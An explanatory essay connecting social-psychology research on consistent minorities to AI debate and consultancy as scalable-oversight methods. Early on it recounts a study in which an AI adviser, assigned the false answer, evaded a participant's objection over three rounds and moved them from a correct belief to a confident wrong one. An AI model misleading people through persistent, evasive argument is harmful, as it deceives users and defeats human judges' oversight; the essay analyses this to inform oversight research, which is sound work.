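# How a persistently consistent AI dissenter shifts human judgment, and what that means for debate

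## Minority influence, AI debate and the question that joins them

Minority influence is the change that one person or a few people cause in the judgments of a group that mostly disagrees with them. Social psychologists have studied it since the late 1960s, and their best-known finding is that a minority has more effect when it never changes its answer. In AI debate, an idea from 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person decides which answer is right. Both subjects are relevant when an AI system keeps to an answer that the person talking with it thinks is wrong. Does the AI's persistence change people's judgments the way a consistent human minority does, and should it?

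*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) includes the transcript of one such exchange. A participant had to decide whether air-conditioning systems carry droplets laden with the coronavirus, and correctly believed that they do, with a confidence of 75 out of 100. An AI adviser then argued that the claim was false. It cited a study of transmission in a Guangzhou restaurant and blamed the direction of the airflow, not the air conditioner. The participant asked why the air conditioning in an infected person's home would not have droplets in it. The AI replied that studies had found viral RNA in ventilation systems but had linked no infections to it. When the participant asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that could contain the virus, the AI answered that they can, but that this does not mean they spread infection. After the third round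 the participant wrote that this was good to hear, and switched to "false" with a confidence of 100.

The AI never really answered the objection. The claim was that the systems carry droplets, but the AI kept addressing whether they are a main route of infection. It gave the same verdict three times, with citations, but the researchers had assigned it that verdict and would have had it defend "true" if the assignment had gone the other way. Its persistence should therefore have carried no weight. It is harder to say how much the persistence influenced the participant, because the participant also read three rounds of one-sided argument. The outcome was not unusual. About half of the participants who started with the right answer and faced an AI defending the wrong one ended up wrong.

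### Majorities, minorities and private belief

Research on minority influence grew out of research on majority influence. In the 1950s the American psychologist Solomon Asch sat one student among a group of actors and had everyone say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People judging alone almost never got this wrong. On 12 of 18 trials the actors all gave the same wrong answer. Across several versions of the experiment, including the one in Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), students went along with the actors on about a third of those trials. They conformed less when they could write their answers down or when one actor gave the correct answer, but conformity returned if that actor joined the majority halfway through.

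Minority influence experiments reverse the arrangement by making the actors the minority and testing whether they can sway the majority. The French psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues ran the founding experiment in 1969. Two actors called blue slides green and swayed some of the four real participants, but only when the actors said green every time.

Students conformed less when they answered on paper, which suggests that some of them had never changed their minds. Psychologists call this compliance, meaning outward agreement without a change in private belief. *Conformity and Deviance*, a university text, contrasts it with private acceptance, where belief and behaviour change together. Conversion is a change in private belief that may not show in public answers. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task*, described it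 as adopting another view "without necessarily being aware of the change". Usage varies a little. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* describes conversion as usually showing in public too, whereas Moscovici and Personnaz expected people to avoid siding openly with a deviant and to shift once they were alone.

Indirect change is change on a related question that the dissenter did not argue about. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) looked for something like it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In one example, a judge reads a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answers a question about an accident in 2000. Delayed change is absent or small at first and appears or grows later. A persuasion evaluation, which tests how far an AI system moves people's beliefs or actions, will miss both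 kinds of change if it includes only one question, on the topic argued, straight after the conversation.

Consistency means keeping the same position over time or, for several dissenters, all holding the same position. Moscovici and Personnaz thought it signals that the minority has a clear view, is committed to it and will not yield. People first assume the dissenter is wrong, then begin to check whether the dissenter has a point. The conflict is sharper, on their account, when people can't easily attribute the dissent to something like bad motives or bad eyesight. Rigidity is consistency without any concession or adjustment to the case or to what others say. The air-conditioning AI was consistent without being wholly rigid, because it granted that air conditioners can recirculate air but kept its verdict.

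An AI dissenter is an AI system that argues against the position of the person or group it is talking with. It can be a minority even when it faces only one person, because minority status depends on where that person thinks most people stand. Moscovici and Personnaz paired one participant with one actor, and made the actor a minority by giving the participant a sheet on which the actor's answer made up 18.2% of earlier responses. The reliance on perception is a weak point in the analogy, because someone who thinks a well-referenced AI represents expert opinion may respond to it as they would to a majority.

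### How debate and consultancy work

People train many AI systems by rating their outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, the training rewards sounding true. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, and debate is one proposed solution.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and training rewards each agent for winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time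 for Bali, and the Bali agent answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, and need not have thought of passports beforehand.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems. A judge checking a single answer unaided could settle only questions in NP, a class contained in PSPACE. Whether any of this carries over to people depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which researchers are still testing.

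The game also penalises changing answers. If the Alaska agent responds to the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, it loses. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned the game into an experiment with human judges:

1. The judge sees a question about a science fiction story, with one right and one wrong answer, but has not read the story. The judge states a probability for each answer.
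2. Two debaters who can read the story each defend one answer, which the researchers assign at random. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. Judge and debaters then take turns. A debater's turn runs to 750 characters, of which 250 may be verbatim quotations that the judge can trust.
4. At each turn the judge revises the probabilities and either stops or pays a small penalty to go on.

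The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately with 50% on the right answer scores −1. One who continues twice and ends on 80% scores about −0.42, and one who ends on 5% scores below −4. Over many debates, judges score best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

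Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues to the judge for one answer, which is right half the time. Nobody argues the other side, and the consultant gets twice as many characters as a debater so that the judge reads as much per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback. It also resembles an everyday situation. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

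An ordinary assistant is not told to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and some researchers have moved away from that baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also drops forced advocacy of false answers, and its version of debate adds a critic whose role is closer to checking than to advocacy.

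The details differ enough between studies to affect what a result means.

| | Irving and colleagues (proposal) | Michael and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Any | Reading comprehension, story hidden from judge | Is a COVID-19 claim true or false? | Which of two statements about a little-known technology or discovery is true? |
| Who argues | Two AI agents | People, or GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
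| Who picks the answers | The agents | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers |
| Length of debate | Up to a set limit | Until the judge stops | Three rounds | Three turns per debater |
| Judge's part in debate | Reads | Comments, asks, decides when to stop | Asks questions between rounds | Reads a finished transcript |
| Judge reports | The winner | Probability of each answer, every turn | True or false, with 0–100 confidence, before and after | One statement, with 0–100 confidence, before and after |

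*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as still the leading proposal of its kind, but doubts that human judges will be able to follow the arguments as models further surpass them. A judge who cannot follow an argument can still use other cues, such as how firmly each side stands by its answer.

### How an AI dissenter differs from a human one

The actors in the classic experiments also followed a script, so in one sense their persistence was as uninformative as the air-conditioning AI's. But the participants did not know about the script. They had every reason to assume the dissenter was reporting what he or she saw, which is usually a sensible assumption when a person persists.

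For one thing, a person who holds out against a group faces awkwardness and sometimes ridicule, and observers give credit for it. Moscovici and Personnaz reported that people see confidence in one's opinion as a type of courage. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Minority Influence* (2016) adds that minorities do best when they make significant personal sacrifices and seem to act on principle. An AI system has no standing in the group to lose, and it can disagree a tenth time as easily as the first.

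It may also have an assigned position, an answer that someone told it to defend whether or not it would give that answer itself. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a dissenter is right, once the dissenter has held out, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(holds out | right) / P(holds out | wrong).

Suppose that people hold out under pressure four times in five when they are right and two times in five when they are wrong. Holding out is then twice as likely when they are right, so it doubles the odds that they are. The air-conditioning participant gave "true" a 75% chance and "false" a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3 for "false". A human dissenter's persistence in defending "false" would alone raise those odds to 2 to 3, a 40% chance. An AI ordered to defend "false" is equally likely to hold out whether it is right or wrong, so its persistence should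 leave the chance at 25%, and only its arguments can properly change it. If an AI has no such orders and tends to give way when it is wrong, its persistence does carry some information.

Agreement among several dissenters raises a similar problem, because copies of an AI system tend to agree with one another. Two people who reach the same unpopular answer separately are stronger evidence than one, and in the example above a second independent holdout would raise the chance from 40% to 57%. A second copy of the same model with the same instructions would add almost nothing. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters, and they told each to stick to a line of reasoning that fitted its side. Without those instructions, the two might have drifted towards the same position in different words, so both their disagreement and its consistency came partly from the instructions.

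### Number, argument and consistency

Discussions of a "persistent" dissenter easily confuse the number of dissenters, the quality of their arguments and their consistency, each of which can change a judgment without the others. Asch varied the number of opponents. A single opponent had little effect, two or three had much more, and adding people after that made no further difference. The blue-slide experiment varied consistency and kept the number of actors at two in every group. Nobody offered arguments, only the word "green".

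AI experiments rarely isolate one factor this well. Moving from consultancy to debate adds a second AI and a set of counterarguments, while every AI in both procedures stands by its answer to the end. A difference in results between the two is therefore little evidence about the effect of consistency. To isolate that effect, an experimenter would need to compare AI systems that stand firm with AI systems that waver, keeping their number and the quality of their arguments the same. This is hard to arrange because a concession takes up words and usually gives the judge an argument for the other side. The following sections note whether each experiment varied the number of AI systems, their arguments or their consistency.

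## The blue and green slides: consistency, and where rigidity fails

The blue-slide experiment comes close to a comparison that AI studies rarely make, because the experimenters mainly varied how consistently the two actors gave their answer. In *Influence of a Consistent Minority*, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) concluded that a consistent style "insures the adoption of their point of view", which is a strong claim given that more than nine in ten answers stayed correct.

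### Thirty-six blue slides

Coggle's *Moscovici et al 1969*, a set of student notes on the paper, describes much of the procedure. The participants were women studying liberal arts, law or social science, and the experimenters told them the study was about colour perception. Four participants and two actors sat in a row in front of a screen. All six first took a colour-vision test together. The test excluded anyone with abnormal vision and showed the participants that everyone could see normally, so they could not later blame the actors' answers on bad eyesight.

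The experimenters then projected a set of six blue slides, three brighter than the rest, six times in varying order. On each of the 36 trials, everyone named the colour aloud and rated the brightness from 0 to 5. In 32 groups, the actors said "green" every time. In 11 other groups, they said "green" 24 times and "blue" 12 times, in random order. Each of these 43 groups had four participants, giving 172 in all, which matches the total in a second set of study notes, *Moscovici et al 1969*. In the control condition, six participants answered in private, with no actors among them.

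The handbook chapter *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. It also reports those of *Studies in social influence III* (Moscovici and Lage, 1976), which repeated the experiment and added groups in which four actors faced two participants.

| Who the participants faced | "Green" answers, 1969 | "Green" answers, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Two actors, always "green" | 8.42% | 10.07% |
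| Two actors, "green" two times in three | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Four actors, always "green" | not tested | 40.16% |
| Four actors, sometimes "blue" | not tested | 12.07% |
| No actors | 0.25% | 1.22% |

The effect is small in absolute terms. Over 36 slides, 8.42% comes to about three "green" answers per person, and according to Simply Psychology, only about a third of the participants ever said "green". The result held up when Moscovici and Lage repeated the experiment, and in both years the wavering minority had almost no effect. But consistency also helped majorities. Four actors had far more effect when they never wavered, though even a wavering four drew slightly more "green" answers than the consistent two.

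Textbooks disagree about the main figure, the share of the majority's answers that were "green". Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives 18%, while Butera and colleagues give 8.42%. A likely explanation is that the "green" answers were concentrated in some groups. According to the notes on Coggle, participants yielded in 14 of the 32 groups (43.75%). If all the "green" answers came from those 14 groups, the rate within them would be about 19%. The textbook may have reported the rate for those groups as the rate for everyone.

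### What the comparison isolates

The control group differed from the steady-minority group in two ways. It had no minority, and its participants answered privately instead of speaking in front of five people. Comparing steady actors with wavering ones is better because the setting and the number of actors stayed the same, and the actors gave no reasons in either case.

The comparison is still imperfect because the wavering actors said "green" a third less often. If "green" answers rose in proportion to how often people heard the word, the wavering actors should have drawn about 5.6%, two thirds of 8.42%. They drew 1.25%, so lower exposure probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

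The kind of wavering matters more for applying the result elsewhere. The actors saw the same six slides repeatedly and gave "blue" answers at random, so they could call a slide green in one round and blue in the next for no visible reason. This erratic behaviour is quite different from changing an answer in response to a good argument, which no dissenter in the experiment did.

The experimenters varied how independent the two actors seemed, but not whether they agreed with each other. In 12 groups the actors sat side by side and answered first and second, while in 20 groups they sat apart and answered first and fourth. The seating and answering order made no difference to the results, although two people who seem to judge separately ought to have more influence than two who might be copying.

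The participants also heard one another. Nemeth (1982), in *Estabilidad de la posición de una facción e influencia*, describes a sequence she saw repeatedly in her own experiments. At first the group mocks the dissenter. If the dissenter persists, one member begins to doubt or moves a little, and then others follow. Members of the same majority ended up more like one another than like members of other majorities. The bunching in the slide experiment fits this pattern, so part of the 8.42% may come from participants influencing one another after the actors had moved only the first of them.

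### The colour test afterwards

After the slides, a second researcher, supposedly working on an unrelated project about vision, asked participants from ten groups for help. They sat behind cardboard screens and wrote down their answers as they viewed 16 coloured disks ranging from blue to green. Three were plainly blue, three were plainly green, and people might call the other ten either colour. Each disk appeared for five seconds, and the whole set appeared ten times in random order.

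Participants who had sat with the steady actors began calling the disks green at a point where the control participants still called them blue, but those who had sat with the wavering actors did not. More surprisingly, Moscovici and Personnaz report that the shift was more likely among people who had never said "green" in front of the group than among those who had, which is the first evidence for conversion.

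The disk test shows that the actors' influence outlasted their presence and extended to objects they had never named, but not whether it changed what participants saw. Moscovici and Personnaz were unsure about this themselves. The participants had spent a session hearing "green" used oddly, and they may have become readier to use the word for doubtful cases without seeing anything differently. That worry led to an experiment with afterimages, which has a troubled history of its own.

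### From persistence to re-examination

Why should repeating a wrong answer have any effect? Moscovici's explanation runs through what people infer about the person who repeats it.

It starts with a conflict, because people expect others with normal eyesight to agree about a colour, and two of the six do not. The first response is often contempt. In a mock trial that Nemeth and a colleague ran in 1974, an actor argued for a low payment to an injured person. The participants laughed at him, and one threatened to hurt him to demonstrate the "pain and suffering" in the case.

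Giving in would end the conflict and let everyone forget it, but when the dissenters persist, the others have to explain why. *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latane and Wolf, 1981) describes how consistent behaviour gives dissenters influence by making them look confident and committed. Standing alone strengthens this impression, because a lone dissenter is easy to notice and has the most to fear from the group's displeasure.

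In the last step, people look at the slide again and try to see what the dissenter sees, because someone who seems sure, seems sane and gains nothing by disagreeing might have noticed something. Moscovici and Personnaz thought that participants faced with a whole group saying "green" were instead preoccupied with why they did not see the colour like everyone else. They attended to what people said and paid little attention to the slide, so their private judgment did not change. This would explain how a majority could draw 40% "green" answers in 1976 without affecting results on the disk test, while a minority drew only 10% but did affect them.

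If this account is right, a minority should have little influence at first, because a reputation for certainty takes time to build. Nemeth reports that people often conform to a majority on the first trial, whereas a minority rarely has any effect on the first trials or in the first minutes of a discussion. The last step of the account has less support. People might say "green" more often because they have looked harder at the slide or because they are tired of the disagreement, and the number of "green" answers doesn't show which.

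Latane and Wolf doubted that minorities need an explanation of their own. On their theory, the effect of any group of people on someone depends on their strength (such as status or ability), their closeness and their number. If strength and closeness stay the same, the effect is

*I* = *sN*ᵗ,

where *N* is the number of people, *s* is the effect of one person and *t* is below 1, so that each extra person adds less than the last. With *t* at one half, four dissenters have twice the effect of one. Majorities simply have a larger *N*.

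The best test of whether the number of dissenters matters is a 1977 experiment by Nemeth and two colleagues, who put six participants with one, two, three or four actors. The actors called every blue slide "blue-green". Participants said "blue-green" more often than a control group did, whatever the number of actors, and three actors had more influence than one or two. Latane and Wolf found that a square-root curve fitted the results slightly better than a straight line, though they warned that participants answered publicly, so each one who gave way enlarged the minority for the next. The number of dissenters therefore matters, contrary to Moscovici's view that adding members tends to weaken a minority by making it less consistent. But it can't explain the gap between 8.42% and 1.25%, because both conditions had two actors. To explain that gap, the theory would have to count consistency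 as part of a person's strength, which brings back most of Moscovici's explanation.

### Answers that follow the slides

If the impression of certainty is what matters, repeating one word is only one way to create it. Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki tested this in 1974. They again used bright and dim blue slides in random order, but let people name more than one colour for a slide. In some groups, the two actors said "green" every time. In others, they said "green" to the bright slides and "green-blue" to the dim ones, or the other way round. In another condition, the actors gave these two answers at random, each about half the time.

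The random answers had no influence. The answers that followed brightness swayed participants on about a fifth of trials, according to Simply Psychology, and had more influence than always answering "green". Butera and colleagues add that participants thought the actors who followed brightness were more confident than those who only said "green", and were more inclined to think these actors saw colours better than they did themselves. This is direct evidence for the middle step in Moscovici's explanation, for which the 1969 answers were only suggestive.

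The contrast between the random and the patterned answers is in some ways better evidence than the original experiment. Both sets of actors used the same words in about the same proportions and never called a slide plain blue, so they differed only in how their words related to the slides. People seem to have treated a change of answer as consistent when they could see what it depended on.

Unvarying answers can work, although summaries of the experiment often give the impression that they fail. Nemeth describes another condition in which the actors said "blue-green" to every slide, and this worked as well as the patterned answers. So the problem with always saying "green" may have been less that it was monotonous than that it was implausible. "Blue-green" is nearly true of a blue slide, whereas "green" is plainly false, and someone who keeps repeating a plainly false answer, ignoring every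 difference between the slides, may seem more stuck than certain. The experiment doesn't settle which of the two faults made the constant "green" fail.

### Juries, bargaining and slogans

Unlike the colour of a slide, a sum of money can be negotiated. In an experiment that textbooks credit to Nemeth, three participants and one actor had to agree on compensation for the victim of a ski-lift accident. tutor2u's *Study Notes* describe two versions. In one, the actor argued for a low sum and refused to move, which had little or no effect on the others. In the other, the actor began equally low but then offered slightly more, and Simply Psychology reports that the majority moved towards the actor's position as well.

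Bargaining may explain this apparently serious exception to the rule that consistency wins, which Simply Psychology presents as a real one. A group that must agree on one figure is bargaining, and people who receive a concession commonly make one in return. They may have lowered the sum they would sign without changing their view of what the victim deserved. The agreed payment is a public outcome, so it can't show whether they changed their minds or only traded concessions. The evidence also seems thinner than its fame suggests, because the 1986 article that Simply Psychology cites for it, *Differential contributions of majority and minority influence*, sounds from its title like a theoretical paper.

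In Nemeth's other jury work, the dissenters held the views they argued for. She asked people for their verdict in a murder case and then formed 37 groups of six, each split four against two. When the two favoured acquittal, they won in 7 groups and lost in 7, and 5 groups reached no verdict. When the two favoured conviction, they won in one group and lost in 16, and one group reached no verdict. A minority's chances evidently depended heavily on which verdict it favoured. The winning side also talked more. A lead of more than seven comments for one verdict predicted the outcome in all but one of the groups, however many people had made the comments. Some of those comments probably came from members who had already switched sides, so the lead may have been partly a result of winning. In a separate study with a real courtroom and a presiding judge, every group reached the verdict its initial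 majority favoured.

The psychologist Gabriel Mugny separated firmness from stubbornness more deliberately. Mugny (1975) brought negotiation into the subject in *Negotiations, image of the other and the process of minority influence*, and in 1982 collected the series of experiments that followed. In Mugny's view, a political minority faces two audiences. It must refuse to compromise with those in power, or nobody will recognise it as an alternative. But it also hopes to win over the general population, who will resist if it treats them as opponents too.

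In the experiments, participants read texts by ecologist, antimilitarist or xenophobic groups. Mugny kept the content consistent and altered the slogans. A rigid group declared itself "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, while a flexible group was only "rather" in favour on some of them. Readers rated the two as equally consistent but saw that one was more flexible. The flexible groups generally had more influence on the questions the texts argued about. On related questions the texts didn't address, the two had about the same influence. Rigidity therefore seems to have discouraged people from agreeing openly more than it kept them from being influenced.

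Rigidity did the most harm when readers could attribute it to something peculiar about the group, such as its members' psychology. This fits well with Moscovici's mechanism, in which persistence makes people re-examine the issue only as long as they can't explain the persistence away. The members' psychology gave readers such an explanation, just as bad eyesight would have in the slide experiment.

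Mugny's comparison has a weakness, though, because being "rather" in favour is also a milder opinion than being "absolutely" in favour. Readers may have found the flexible groups easier to agree with because they were asking for less, and the ratings of consistency don't rule this out.

### Dissenters who are playing a part

People can explain persistence away even more easily when they know that someone asked for it. Organisations often appoint a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the favoured plan, hoping to get the benefits of dissent without the ill feeling. Nemeth tested whether this works in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

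In the first experiment, begun in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands of $75,000. Nemeth knew from earlier testing that participants would prefer a low sum, and all of them chose one below $150,000. Each participant then read messages that supposedly came from the other three but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued for a high sum out of conviction, or argued for a high sum because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments for the high sum were identical in both cases.

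Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the real dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and these were balanced between the two sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their initial view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then looked for a version of the role that might work better. Groups of four discussed a management problem on screen for eight rounds, and one member was an actor typing from a script. The script never changed, but what the others knew about the actor did:

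- The actor was a real dissenter, and nobody had asked for the dissent.
- The actor was a devil's advocate whose own opinion the others did not know.
- The actor was a devil's advocate who, as the others knew, really agreed with the majority.
- The actor was a devil's advocate who, as the others knew, really believed the dissenting case.

Participants then wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could. With the real dissenter, they produced more solutions, and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ on any measure. Even an advocate who believed the script, and was known by everyone to believe it, did no better than one who disagreed with it. Nemeth's 2018 account ranks the conditions but doesn't give averages, so the size of real dissent's advantage can't be determined from it.

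Most people would not have predicted the result about the sincere advocate. It makes more sense if people respond to persistence that the dissenter could have given up. An advocate with an assignment has no such choice, so people learn as little from her persistence as from that of an AI under orders. Nemeth similarly suggests that someone playing a part cannot be persuaded to change position, and that people who know this engage with that person differently. This reasoning doesn't justify how participants treated the arguments, which were the same in every condition and deserved the same attention no matter who typed them.

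In these experiments, Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions rather than measuring persuasion. A group might think less widely in response to a devil's advocate and still move towards the advocate's answer. The experiments do suggest that an AI system that people know is defending an assigned position will not prompt the same re-examination as a colleague who disagrees.

### Keeping a position and conceding a point

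"Flexibility" covers several different acts in this research. The actor in the ski-lift case gave up part of the position by agreeing to a higher sum. Mugny's flexible groups kept their position but stated some of it less absolutely. In the brightness experiment, the actors changed their answer from slide to slide but kept to one way of judging, so they conceded nothing. The wavering actors of 1969 abandoned their answer a third of the time without a reason, and of the four acts, only this one clearly made a minority lose its influence.

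A dissenter can therefore grant that an objection is correct, narrow a claim or admit to being unsure about a detail, and still give the same verdict at the end, as the air-conditioning AI did. Conversely, someone can dispute every point and then settle for a different figure.

None of these experiments varied whether dissenters kept their verdict separately from whether they granted good objections. That would take four kinds of dissenter, one for each combination of keeping or changing the verdict and granting good objections or none. The slide experiments could not have included them, because the participants never raised an objection for the actors to grant.

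## Private, indirect and delayed change: the afterimage experiment and the 97-study review

In 1980 Moscovici developed his explanation of the slide experiments into conversion theory. He argued that people who disagree with a majority mostly ask why they differ from everyone else, which he called comparison, while people who disagree with a persistent minority look at the subject again, which he called validation.

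These two processes imply different results depending on how and when an experimenter measures change. Majorities should have more influence in public, because agreeing with them is easy and agreeing with a minority is embarrassing. In private the embarrassment matters less, and only people who faced a minority have re-examined the subject, so minorities should have more influence. Their advantage should extend to related questions, where changing an answer doesn't mean siding with anyone. It should also last or grow, because re-examination takes time and people are reluctant to agree while the dissenter is present. The majority's effect should disappear once the majority has left.

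### The afterimage experiment

The disk test could not show whether participants saw colours differently or had only become more inclined to say "green", so Moscovici and Personnaz looked for a measure that a change of vocabulary couldn't affect. People who look at a colour for a few seconds and then turn to a white screen see an afterimage in the complementary colour, which is yellow-orange for blue and red-purple for green. A participant who had only picked up the word "green" should still report yellow-orange, while one who had come to see the slide as greener should report something nearer red-purple. Participants had nothing to imitate, because none of them knew about complementary colours and they never heard the actor name an afterimage.

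The participants were 46 women studying at the University of Paris. Each sat in a dark room with one actor and saw the same blue slide repeatedly, for ten seconds at a time, followed by twenty seconds of blank screen. The session had four phases:

1. On five trials, the participant and the actor privately wrote down the colour of the slide and of the afterimage. The experimenter then handed out a sheet of invented results from earlier participants. In the majority condition, 81.8% of them had supposedly seen green, like the actor, and 18.2% blue. In the minority condition, the percentages were the other way round.
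2. On 15 trials, they named the colour of the slide aloud. The actor went first and always said "green".
3. On 15 trials, they again wrote down both colours in private. The actor then said she had an urgent appointment and left.
4. The participant did five more private trials alone.

In a control group, participant and actor wrote down their answers throughout, and nobody saw any percentages.

The actor had little effect on what people said about the slide. "Green" answers rose by about 5%, came from roughly five people, and were no more common in one condition than in the other. Butera and colleagues suggest that a single actor facing a single participant put too little pressure on her, whatever was written on the sheet. The afterimage results were different. Participants rated the afterimages from 1 (yellow) to 9 (purple), so a higher score means a colour nearer the complement of green.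 The second experiment in the table repeated the first with 14 people in each condition and five trials in each phase.

| | Before | After, actor present | After, actor gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, minority (standardised) | −0.20 | +0.27 | +0.34 |
| First experiment, majority (standardised) | +0.20 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| First experiment, control (standardised) | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
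| Second experiment, minority (1–9 scale) | 5.10 | 6.35 | 6.59 |
| Second experiment, majority (1–9 scale) | 5.06 | 4.85 | 4.71 |

As the theory predicts, only the minority shifted the afterimage towards red-purple, and the shift was slightly larger once the actor had gone. But the first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Moscovici and Personnaz standardised its scores within each phase, which sets the average over all participants to zero. When one group rises, the others have to fall, so the decline in the majority group means little. The minority group also started 0.4 standard deviations below the majority group, before anyone had said "green", and some of its rise may have been a drift back towards the average. The second experiment has neither problem. Its groups started almost level, and the minority group rose by 1.5 points on the nine-point scale.

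No participant in the first experiment admitted to being influenced. They tended to rate the actor as more competent when she spoke for a majority and more convincing when she spoke for a minority, though neither difference reached statistical significance.

In the second experiment, participants averaged about 5 on the scale, or plain red, before anyone had tried to influence them, even though the complement of blue is yellow-orange, which is 2. Moscovici and Personnaz warned that afterimages are unstable and poorly understood, and called their effect "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

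### Looking harder at a greenish slide

Butera and colleagues summarise two replications published in the same journal issue as the experiment. Doms and Van Avermaet found the shift with a majority as well as a minority. Sorrentino, King and Leo studied only a minority, and found the shift only among participants who were suspicious about the experiment.

Moscovici and Personnaz answered the first of these in a note added to their proofs. They pointed out that it had confirmed their minority result, and that the majority's effect had appeared when the actor left, so her departure might have caused it separately. They added that even a complete failure to replicate would not have shown that majority and minority influence are the same, because laboratory results are only limited evidence against what happens in reality. That last argument would protect the theory from any experiment, so it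 also weakens the support their own experiments give it.

The British psychologist Robin Martin worked out a likely explanation for the mixed results. The blue slide also let through a good deal of green light, so someone who looked at it more closely might see a redder afterimage without having adopted the actor's view. If so, closer attention to a pure blue slide should shift the afterimage the opposite way. Martin tested this in 1995, and the afterimage shifted as predicted, whether the actor spoke for a majority or a minority.

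Five more studies followed in 1998. The shift towards red-purple appeared with both kinds of source and was stronger in suspicious participants. In the studies with more trials after the influence than before it, the shift also grew from trial to trial within a phase. The first Paris experiment had the same imbalance, with five trials before and 15 after. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because that experiment's control group had the same number of trials and showed no such shift, and the second experiment had equal numbers of trials throughout.

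Martin's results fit the simpler idea that a strange answer makes people look harder, whoever gives it. This idea keeps Moscovici's claim that dissent prompts re-examination but drops the claim that only minorities have this effect. With the pure blue slide, looking harder moved people away from the actor's answer, so a persistent dissenter may get people to look without controlling what they find. That is reassuring when people can check the object themselves, but the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates could not read the story and had only the debaters' arguments and quotations to re-examine.

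Other experiments give better evidence that minorities direct attention to the subject. In one from 1985, participants discussed abortion with actors who formed either a majority or a minority of the group, then listened to a recording and reported what they had been thinking. As the discussion went on, the negative thoughts of participants facing a lone dissenter turned increasingly to the content, while those facing a majority thought more about their relations with the others. Nemeth and Wachtler (1983) asked groups to find a standard figure hidden in more complicated ones. Participants copied a majority of four actors more than a minority of two, but with the minority they found more correct figures that no actor had named, even when the actors were wrong.

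A 1984 experiment by Mugny shows how easily a minority's indirect influence can disappear. On a task like Asch's, a minority had indirect influence but no direct influence, as conversion theory predicts. Mugny then told other participants that the task involved optical illusions and had them confirm this with a ruler. The minority lost all its influence, and the majority gained both direct and indirect influence. An illusion explains how a sincere person with good eyesight can be wrong, so people don't need to look for truth in the minority's answer. People who know that AI systems sometimes make things up have a similar explanation for an AI's dissent.

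### What 97 experiments showed

*Minority Influence: A Meta-Analytic Review of Social Influence Processes* (Wood, Lundgren and colleagues, 1994) combined the results of 97 experiments. It separated people's public and private answers on the issue from indirect measures, which are private answers that people did not connect with the dissenter's appeal. In an example from *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996), a source argues that corporations are mainly to blame for pollution, and the indirect question is whether individuals are.

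Compared with people who received no message, those who heard from a minority showed small to moderate agreement with it on the issue itself, about equally in public and in private. They showed significantly more agreement on indirect measures. The comparison between minorities and majorities gave conversion theory less support.

| Measure | Conversion theory expects more change from | The review found more change from |
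|---|---|---|
| Public answer on the issue | Majorities | Majorities |
| Private answer on the issue | Minorities | Majorities |
| Indirect measure | Minorities | Neither |

So minorities were not more influential than majorities on any of the three measures. Privacy made little difference to minorities' influence, which depended instead on whether a question was visibly about the dissenter's position.

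Wood and colleagues' interpretation is that people don't want to be the sort of person who agrees with a deviant group, even in their own eyes. It can be put as simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the effect of the arguments, *r* the reluctance to side with a minority and *c* the attraction of siding with a majority. Then:

- A minority's direct influence is *a* − *r*.
- A majority's direct influence is *a* + *c*.
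- Either one's indirect influence is *a*, because nobody notices that they are taking sides.

This explains the whole pattern without assuming that minorities make anyone think harder. It also implies that the gap between direct and indirect influence should be widest for groups that people look down on, which the review also found. The gap appeared in studies whose minority was an unusual social group, such as gay students or an international feminist organisation. When the minority was described only as a percentage, such as 18% of the population, direct and indirect influence were about equal.

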